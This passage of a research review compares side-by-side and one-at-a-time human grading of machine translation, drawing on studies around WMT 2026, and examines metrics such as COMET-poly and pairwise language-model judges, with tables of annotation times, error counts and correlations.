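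The new instructions had an effect even without side-by-side grading. In a small trial with one translation per screen, annotators marked 3.5 errors per segment with the new instructions and 2.8 with standard ESA. The average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, and the time per segment rose slightly, from 151 to 167 seconds.

The main campaign used 97 segments of English news, social media posts and videos, each with nine machine translations and one human translation into Japanese. The researchers added two duplicates to check whether annotators repeated their own grades. Professional translators saw one, two, three or four of these twelve versions per screen.

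| Translations per screen | Time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Time per marked error | Gap between two annotators' scores | Gap between an annotator's two scores for the same translation | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.8 s | 1.9 | 40.5 s | 20.0 | 9.7 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 1.3 | 42.2 s | 19.0 | 14.1 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 1.5 | 35.3 s | 17.0 | 10.5 | 76.9 |
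| 4 | 59.3 s | 1.6 | 38.2 s | 19.0 | 8.4 | 76.8 |

Annotators worked 31% faster with three translations on the screen than with one, and they agreed with each other more. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three for these reasons. But annotators were no better at repeating their own scores with three translations, and with two they were clearly worse.

Annotators in the paper marked fewer errors whenever they saw several translations, and the scores they gave rose by 4 to 7 points on average. These results don't support the paper's opening drawing, in which pointwise graders overlook errors that contrastive graders find. The annotators may have dropped marks that a comparison showed to be unfair, become more lenient, or missed more errors because there was more text on the screen. The data can't separate these possibilities because nobody had planted errors in the translations or listed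 the real ones.

Much of the time saved also comes from graders making fewer marks. Time per segment is the number of marks multiplied by the time per mark. Going from one translation to three cut the number of marks by about 21% and the time per mark by 13%. With two translations, the time per mark didn't fall. Reading the source only once should save some time, but graders could also be faster partly because they check less thoroughly.

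Both experiments probably understate the benefit of comparison, because the people who graded one translation at a time also saw the others. The annotators who saw one translation per screen still graded all twelve versions of the document in a row, and in Song and colleagues' pointwise condition the same people graded every system's translation. By the fifth English version of the hospital letter, a grader has probably read "Thursday" several times. Neither study included people who had seen only candidate A, as a reader or a company that buys a single system would.

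*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) gives the best evidence that standard grading misses errors, whatever the cause. In the study, 13 professional translators with linguistics or translation degrees re-graded 497 English–Russian segments from WMT 2024. Each segment had eight translations, seven by machines and one by a human. The translators used a new protocol called RATE, marking each error with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, then scoring accuracy and fluency separately. A second group, in-house evaluators with good English but not necessarily any translation training, used ESA.

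| | WMT annotators, ESA | In-house evaluators, ESA | Professional translators, RATE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translations shown together | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Median time per segment and translation | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors marked per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Share of the RATE errors they also marked | 21% | 52% | – |

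The professional translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators had found only about a fifth of the errors the translators marked. Some of the extra marks must reflect differences of opinion, since even two in-house evaluators working on the same segment overlapped in only 59% of their marks. But opinion can't easily explain a sevenfold difference in the number of marked errors, especially when the number of major errors rose almost eightfold.

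Popov and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the annotators, noting that their in-house group marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators under the same protocol. But that group also saw eight translations at a time instead of one, and spent more than four times as long on each. The study can't show how much each of these differences contributed. In the Japanese experiment, where similar annotators used the same instructions and only the number of translations changed, the number of marks went down. Together, the two studies suggest that who the annotators are and how long they spend matter more for finding errors than how many translations they see at once.

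Popov and colleagues also compared the human annotations with xCOMET's. xCOMET marked 81% of the errors that WMT's annotators found, but only 33% of those that the professional translators found. It appears to find most errors when compared with quick human grading, because the graders overlooked many of the same errors or had no time to look for them.

### Whether the better translation comes out ahead

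The protocols hardly differed on which system was better, which matters more to buyers of translation systems than single marks do. In each of the five Chinese–English system pairs, the same system came out ahead under all three of Song and colleagues' protocols. For English–German, this was true of four pairs, and the difference in the fifth was small enough to be chance. When annotators grade many segments, lapses in their marking largely average out, and pointwise grading identifies the better system about as well as direct comparison.

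Comparing translations side by side sometimes gave a more certain result. Pointwise MQM found no significant difference between the Chinese–English systems ONLINE-B and IOL_Research (p = 0.213, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the systems were equally good). Side-by-side MQM found a significant difference (p = 0.014), and ranking found an even clearer one. In English–German, side-by-side MQM had the opposite effect. Pointwise annotators rated the human translation above GPT-4's (p = 0.037), but its lead almost disappeared under side-by-side MQM (p = 0.412). Ranking again put the human translation ahead (p = 0.027).

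On single segments, the result depended much more on the protocol. Pointwise MQM and side-by-side ranking agreed on which translation was better, or on a tie, for only 57% of Chinese–English pairs and 54% of English–German ones. The two side-by-side protocols agreed on 63% for both language pairs. So someone choosing between two translations of one letter would often get a different answer from each protocol. Some of these differences may be corrections, but much of the disagreement is probably noise, because annotators agreed so little with each other.

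The Japanese experiment hints that comparison helps good translations whose merits are hard to see when they are graded alone. Graders who saw one translation per screen placed the human translation fifth of ten, 4.9 points behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. With two per screen, it tied for fourth. With three or four, it came third, 1.9 and 1.4 points behind the leader respectively.

This is limited evidence that graders recognised the better translation, although *Experts, Errors, and Context* had found something similar when professionals replaced crowd workers. The result covers one language pair with 97 segments, and only one point separated the human translation from third place in the single-translation condition. A high rank for the human translation also doesn't prove that the grading was accurate, because WMT's references no longer reliably beat the best systems. In a check on English–Korean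 translations, part of the study described next, three linguistics students compared WMT's human translation with Gemini's side by side and preferred Gemini's in 50% of judgements and the human one in 35%.

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, looked for a flaw that people notice when they compare translations but that doesn't affect their ordinary grades. They took English texts with Korean translations from nine systems and one human, and built shuffled documents in which successive segments came from different translators. This kept the sentence order and content the same but made the style inconsistent. Korean verbs mark the level of politeness, so a shuffled text might go from plain to formal to chatty within three sentences.

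Ten professional translators used ESA to grade coherent documents, shuffled documents and isolated segments, producing 18,420 grades. Coherent documents averaged a score of 86.1 with 2.31 marked errors per segment, and shuffled ones averaged 86.9 with 2.37. The scores were equivalent within the 3-point margin the researchers had set in advance. The translators didn't mark more errors near the points where the style changed. The result for system rankings was less certain, because the Kendall correlation between the two conditions was 0.78 but its confidence interval extended down to 0.54, below the researchers' threshold of 0.667.

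Three other people, researchers in the field, then saw coherent and shuffled versions of the same passage side by side. When asked which one read like the work of a single consistent translator, they chose the coherent version in 87.3% of 102 pairs. The two versions were roughly equal in quality segment by segment, so the raters must have reacted to the consistency.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the protocol is at fault because it gives annotators nowhere to record what they notice. That is plausible, because a politeness level that fits one sentence is wrong only in relation to the next. But the test that showed pairs of translations also asked a different question and used different people. ESA annotators might have noticed the shuffling if asked about it, even without a second version to compare. The experiment didn't cover Contrastive ESA, which asks annotators to check consistency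 across the document but still collects scores segment by segment.

Readers of novels have a different task because they rarely know the source. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, recruited 15 keen readers to compare two English translations of the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. One translation was the published one, and AI agents had drafted, reviewed and revised the other. Each opening ran to about 8,000 words in English. Readers read one version in full and rated it, did the same with the other, and then compared them. After a break of at least a day, they went through the two versions side by side in pieces of about 300 words.

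After reading both versions in full, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases (63%), which could be chance. In the side-by-side reading, they preferred it in 522 of 772 cases (68%), a statistically significant result. The shares are close, but the side-by-side reading had many more judgements, so it could establish a preference of this size more firmly. The significant result does not by itself show that close comparison brought out a difference that normal reading had hidden.

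When readers rated each version on its own, they also found the human translations significantly smoother and significantly more acceptable for publication. The odds of a higher rating were about four times as great for the human version. Half of these ratings came after the reader had finished the other version, so not all were made in isolation. Still, readers didn't need to see the two texts side by side to sense that one was better written. They were poor at identifying which version came from a machine, with only 17 of 30 guesses right, and they tended to prefer the one they believed to be human. Every automatic metric in the study scored the machine's version higher.

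### Order, similarity and strong rivals

The old ranking campaigns gave up side-by-side display partly because candidates affected each other's marks. To check whether contrastive ESA brings this problem back, Zouhar and colleagues shuffled the order of the columns and found that a translation's position made very little difference to its score.

Similar translations could also lower each other's scores. A grader who has found an error in one knows what to look for in the next, and may mark it more harshly than a translation with an unusual error. A decent translation could also look poor beside strong ones. The researchers showed the same translation on several screens, alongside different translations each time, so they could compare its scores.

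| Change in a translation's score (points out of 100) | 2 per screen | 3 per screen | 4 per screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours more similar, by the closest one | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Neighbours more similar, on average | +0.4 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Neighbours stronger, by the best one | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Neighbours stronger, on average | −0.3 | −1.4 | −0.7 |

The similarity of neighbouring translations had no consistent effect on a translation's score, but strong neighbours lowered it every time, usually by less than a point. Zouhar and colleagues consider this harmless because systems differ by more than that. Many do, but with three translations per screen, the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart, and two in the middle were 0.1 points apart. Random assignment of neighbours is therefore essential, because it places every system beside strong and weak ones about equally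 often.

Song and colleagues' data allow a small check on the same worry. Annotators graded GPT-4's English–German translations twice with side-by-side MQM, once next to an online system's translations and once next to the human translations. The standardised scores were nearly the same, at −0.29 and −0.31.

Side-by-side grading also brought scores closer together, which may matter more than its more obvious effects. Two translations of the same text differed by 22.2 points on average when graders saw one per screen. When graders saw three per screen, the average difference was 12.9 points between translations on the same screen and 17.8 between translations on separate screens. Zouhar and colleagues see this as better calibration, and some of it surely is, because inconsistent marking inflates differences. But graders may also hesitate to give very different scores to texts that look alike.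 A grader who sees two nearly identical translations together might score them only a few points apart, even though one gives a patient the wrong day for a clinic visit. Testing both methods on translations with known errors of different severity would show whether the smaller differences are more accurate.

### Contrastive grading at WMT 2026

WMT adopted contrastive grading before anyone could answer these questions. In the spring, WMT (2026) called it one of the year's largest changes but had not yet settled the exact protocol. The reference list of *Hy-MT3* gives the subtitle of the organisers' findings paper as "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

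Kanojia and colleagues counted 23 campaigns and 48 systems in the released data, with 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors, 49.1% of them major. The data include more than one round of grading for about a fifth of the combinations of segment and system, which allows some checks on consistency. Annotators didn't record the type of each error, so it would take further work to find out whether they now catch more wrong numbers, names and weekdays.

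Dynamic sampling complicates the random mixing of rivals because it gives the leading systems more grades, so they appear on more screens as the campaign goes on. If appearing beside strong translations lowers a translation's grade by half a point or more, late grades could be slightly lower than early ones, and the leaders would have more of the late grades. The effect should be small, but it could decide which system ranks first when scores are close.

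WMT also evaluates automatic metrics against the new contrastive grades. It ranks score-predicting metrics by how well they correlate with the grades, and takes the correct answers for its error-marking task from the same annotations. If side-by-side grading makes human scores less noisy, metrics will correlate better with them without having improved, so the 2026 correlations won't be directly comparable with earlier ones. Metrics trained on these grades could also learn from more consistent marking, but by the inheritance argument they would still learn to overlook what most graders miss with several translations in view.

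The task of identifying error-free translations is the most vulnerable to such oversights. WMT also derives the labels for this task from the contrastive grades, and one condition for "error-free" is a minimum score. If annotators mark fewer errors and give higher scores when they see several translations at once, as they did in the Japanese experiment, more segments will pass. If all the English versions of the hospital letter wrongly say "Tuesday", comparing them won't reveal the mistake. If the grader misses it, the letter counts as error-free, and a metric that flags the wrong day loses points for a false alarm.

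## Metrics that compare several translations, 2023 to 2026

Most metrics still receive only one translation at a time, although WMT's annotators now see several on the screen. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* describes an evaluator that scores every system's output independently, which required scoring several hundred thousand system-segment pairs per pass in 2026. The other translations were available in the same file, because WMT26 (2026) gave participants one record for each source segment, containing all the systems' translations.

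### Choosing between candidates and scoring them

MT-Ranker, which Ibraheem Muhammad Moosa, Rui Zhang and Wenpeng Yin presented in 2024, compares two candidate translations without a reference and, as Züfle and colleagues describe it, outputs a binary preference. Unlike COMET-RANK, it takes both candidates as input, so it can use the weekday in candidate B to judge candidate A. For the hospital letter, it would output A or B without indicating whether the better one is good enough to send.

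COMET-poly, by Züfle and colleagues, still produces a score. It predicts the grade of one candidate, as COMET does, but also receives other translations of the same source. The reference-free COMET it builds on has the input

g(s, h) = [s; h; |s − h|; s ⊙ h]

where s and h are the vectors of the source and the candidate. For each additional translation with vector hᵢ, COMET-poly appends

g(h, hᵢ) = [hᵢ; |hᵢ − h|; hᵢ ⊙ h]

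One extra candidate therefore lengthens the input from four vectors to seven. In the hospital letter, the vectors of A and B differ partly because one has "Tuesday" and the other "Thursday", and |hᵢ − h| passes this difference to the network. But the difference and the product are the same whichever of the two candidates the metric is scoring, so they don't indicate which weekday is right. The input also lacks a direct comparison between the source and the alternative, so the network has to work out from the separate vectors which candidate departs from the source. Further alternatives make this easier, because a candidate that differs from all of them stands out.

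Training is mostly unchanged, and the loss is still the squared error against the human grade. The number of extra candidates is fixed, and each must differ from the candidate the model is scoring. One variant predicts the grades of all the candidates at once and averages the squared errors. Another takes the human grades of the extra candidates as input, for cases where people have already graded other systems on the same test.

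The labels in the main experiment were 600,000 DA grades that people gave to one translation at a time in WMT campaigns up to 2023. If most graders overlooked a wrong dose, training with squared error still pushes the metric toward their high average grade, even when its input includes a correct translation. A second translation can help a metric whose vectors barely distinguish the two doses, but it doesn't correct the grades.

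### What an extra candidate adds

Züfle and colleagues trained the models from scratch, as similarly as possible, and tested them on ESA scores from WMT 2024 for eleven language pairs. The table gives Kendall correlations with those scores.

| Input besides source and candidate | No reference | With reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (ordinary COMET) | 0.079 | 0.166 |
| A random alternative | 0.118 | 0.175 |
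| The most similar alternative | 0.127 | 0.180 |
| The most similar alternative and its human grade | 0.207 | 0.243 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 0.079 to 0.118, while its main results show 0.127. The 0.118 figure is for a random alternative, and 0.127 is for the most similar one. However, another table in the paper lists 0.118 for the most similar alternative, so the advantage of choosing a similar alternative over a random one is uncertain.

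All these correlations are very low. Leaving ties aside, a metric with a correlation of 0.127 orders about 56 pairs out of 100 the way people did, compared with 54 for ordinary COMET. Adding the alternative translation raises the correlation by only 0.014 when the metric also has a reference, compared with 0.048 when it doesn't. The reference and the alternative each give the metric another version of the same sentence, so much of what they contribute probably overlaps.

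Supplying the alternative translation's human grade helps much more. Adding a second graded alternative raises the correlation from 0.207 to 0.229, and with three to five alternatives it stays between 0.230 and 0.235.

The test does not suit one of COMET-poly's main uses well. Züfle and colleagues recommend the metric for picking the best of several translations of one source, but their correlations pool the translations of all sources, so a metric can score higher by recognising difficult sources. A low human grade for the alternative translation suggests that the source is difficult, but does not show which of the two translations is better. One of the paper's baselines suggests that this effect is large, since it gives each candidate the COMET score of its most similar alternative instead of its own and still reaches a correlation of 0.064, not far below ordinary COMET's 0.079.

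Ordinary COMET was also unusually weak in this experiment. When the researchers added about 10,000 biomedical translations with MQM marks to the training data, its correlation on the same WMT test rose from 0.079 to 0.187. COMET-poly reached 0.195 with that training, so most of its advantage disappeared. On biomedical texts, COMET-poly did worse than ordinary COMET with both training sets (0.068 against 0.117, and 0.093 against 0.141). It did slightly better, at 0.177 against 0.169, only when the researchers trained both models on WMT data and then on biomedical data. A hospital would have good reason to test COMET-poly on its own letters before relying on it.

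An alternative translation helped most when the translation being scored was bad. It raised the correlation from 0.100 to about 0.158 for translations graded below the median, but only from 0.036 to between 0.039 and 0.048 for those above it. The quality of the alternative made little difference, perhaps because even a bad one rarely contains the same mistake as the translation being scored.

The individual cases are more impressive than the averages. One Czech translation turned "1/3" into "2/3". People gave it 0.5 out of 100, COMET gave it 85, and COMET-poly gave it 3. One Russian output was a refusal to translate a joke. People gave it 5, COMET gave it 87, and COMET-poly gave it 29. Züfle and colleagues found these cases by looking for the largest improvements, so the cases show that an alternative translation can expose a wrong number, but not how often it does.

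Adding an alternative translation to the prompt did not improve a language model's correlation. Llama 3.3 70B, using a GEMBA prompt without a reference, had a correlation of 0.199 without an alternative and 0.185 with the most similar one. Both are well above COMET-poly's 0.127, but Llama took 196 seconds per thousand scores without the alternative, compared with 7 for COMET-poly.

### Language models with two translations in one prompt

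Newer language models rank translations better when they see them side by side. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Prompts* (2026) on 300 English segments, each with two Russian translations. Three professional linguists had marked the errors in every translation, and the researchers used two of the three sets of marks as the standard. A model received either one translation per call (pointwise) or both together (side-by-side), in which case it wrote a separate report on each.

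The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash, the model that changed most, and for human assessors who spoke Russian and good English but had no translation training. Recall is the share of the errors marked by the linguists that a judge also found, precision is the share of a judge's marks that matched the linguists', and F1 combines the two. The last column shows how often the judge's error marks put the right translation ahead.

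| Judge | Translations shown | Recall | Precision | F1 | Serious errors found | Better translation ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 38.9% | 49.1% | 43.4 | 62.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 32.5% | 53.7% | 40.5 | 56.4% | 73.3% |
| Human assessors | 1 | 31.8% | 46.4% | 37.7 | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| Human assessors | side by side | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.8 | 55.7% | 68.0% |

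Gemini also gave separate scores for accuracy and fluency. With both translations in the prompt, it picked the more accurate one in 67.0% of pairs, up from 59.3%, and the more fluent one in 73.9%, up from 67.0%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also improved on both. With only 300 pairs, some of the gains were small enough to be due to chance, such as Claude's rise from 68.3% to 71.0% for accuracy. None of the three models got better at marking errors. They made fewer false marks but missed more real errors.

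A model with two translations in its prompt may focus on their differences, which would help it choose between them but also make it miss errors they share. Counting shared errors separately would test this. For now, Popov and colleagues suggest side-by-side prompts for ranking a fixed set of systems and pointwise prompts for examining a single system.

By contrast, the human assessors found more of the errors the linguists had marked when the assessors saw translations side by side, with about the same precision and in roughly 5% less time. Annotators in the Japanese experiment had marked fewer errors side by side, but that experiment did not compare their marks with those of experts. This study did, so it is better evidence that people can catch more errors when they compare translations. However, the experts had also worked with translations side by side, which may favour assessors who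 worked the same way, and the result covers only one language pair.

Wu and colleagues used a pairwise judge to choose the translations they submitted to WMT in 2026. Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated a text eight times, with every version after the first an attempt to improve on the one before. Gemini-3.5-Flash then ranked the versions within each group by net wins over both orders, as in the team's test on 2025 translations. S[i, j] is 1 if version i wins when it comes first in the prompt, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie, and each version gets

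score(i) = Σ S[i, j] − Σ S[j, i]

summed over all its rivals j. If the judge simply favours whatever comes first, S[A, B] and S[B, A] are both 1, and the pair adds 1 − 1 = 0 to A's score. The winners of the two groups then met the other group's versions. The whole contest took 142 comparisons, where a full one among sixteen versions would have taken 240.

Running both orders was a sensible precaution. In the team's test on Chinese translations from 2025, reversing the order changed Gemini-3.5-Flash's verdict in 13.5% of pairs and the older Gemini-2.5-Flash's in 51.4%. Popov and colleagues found that order did not significantly affect their results, but overall accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions.

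In the final contest, the judge model had also written half the translations. It may favour its own style. Reversing the order of the translations wouldn't remove that bias, and the model's good results on other systems' translations in the 2025 test don't rule it out.

### Shared errors and changing pools

An alternative translation exposes an error only if it doesn't contain the same error. Suppose three of ten systems wrongly write "Tuesday" in the hospital letter. For each of these three, a random alternative also has "Tuesday" with probability 2/9. The most similar alternative may share the error more often, because the matching weekday adds to their similarity. The metric then receives two translations whose agreement looks like confirmation. The consensus selector that kept 87 wrong-language documents for WMT failed in much the same way.

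The pool that Wu and colleagues used carries a similar risk. Each model was given its previous version when it wrote the next one, so a wrong weekday in the first version could easily survive all seven revisions. The judge is more likely to notice the error in the final comparison with another model's translations, if that model got the weekday right.

Results also depend on the rest of the pool. A judge might prefer B to A, A to both C and D, and both C and D to B, with C and D tied. Subtracting losses from wins gives A a score of 1, C and D 0, and B −1. A comes first and B last, yet B would win if A were its only rival. WMT's organisers had met circular judgements of this kind in their ranking campaigns. COMET-poly has a related problem, because it can score the same translation differently when the alternatives change. Züfle and colleagues also point out that it is no use to someone who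 has only one system's output.

The best of eight bad translations still wins the comparison, so winning doesn't make a translation acceptable. To decide whether a letter can go out unchecked, the hospital needs a fixed standard. *Pterodactyl* (2026) describes tuning an evaluator with a definition close to the one WMT used in 2026, under which a segment is error-free if its ESA score is at least 85 and the annotator marked no errors. If two people had annotated a segment, their average score had to reach 85, but only one of them had to have marked no errors. A fixed standard therefore still depends on what each annotator notices. If one overlooks the error "Tuesday" and gives the letter 100, and the other marks it and gives 75, the average is 87.5 and the letter counts as error-free.

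### Contrastive grades as the target

A metric that scores each translation separately can still be tested against grades from people who compared the translations. In 2026, WMT did this with graders who saw three translations per screen.

Zouhar and colleagues found that when graders see three translations on one screen, the grade each translation gets depends slightly on the other two. A metric that receives only the source and one candidate can't predict this part of the grade. Metrics that compare candidates couldn't predict it exactly either, because the test file listed every system's translation but had no field for which three had appeared together. The effect is small and should matter little for most translations.

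A general rise in grades would not affect the metrics' correlations, because adding 5 points to every grade leaves a correlation unchanged. It would matter for finding error-free segments, because WMT26 asked participants to set a score threshold for their metric before the human grades were ready. A threshold tuned on older grades could be too strict for the new ones.

The organisers' measure for single translations suits contrastive grades because it correlates differences between translations on the same screen. A difficult source affects all of those translations, so its effect largely cancels out. A metric therefore gains little from recognising difficult sources, whereas it could gain more in the test of COMET-poly.

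In the results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, Gemini-3.6-Flash led the official entries on this measure. An entry called gemba-poly was far behind, at 0.510. Its name and underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, match those of the prompted judge that Züfle and colleagues had tested with alternative translations. It is unclear from these results whether comparing translations helped, because Gemini is a much newer model and there is no version of gemba-poly without alternatives.

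TransRubric, a Tencent evaluator that scores each translation separately, has the highest figure, 0.744. Tencent calculated this figure itself, using the same underlying model as the leading official entry, and a lead of 0.008 means little. The result still suggests that a metric can agree with contrastive grades as closely as any entry in the table without comparing translations itself.

The language models' lead on single segments is the opposite of what Lavie and colleagues found in 2025. Contrastive grading may not be the reason, because the models, the references and the way agreement was measured also changed.

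Metrics have had little chance to learn from human comparisons of translations. The training data WMT26 listed for participants consists of DA, MQM and ESA grades, along with rankings from 2008 to 2015. Only the rankings are side-by-side judgements, and they concern systems much weaker than today's. The contrastive grades from 2026 could supply newer examples.
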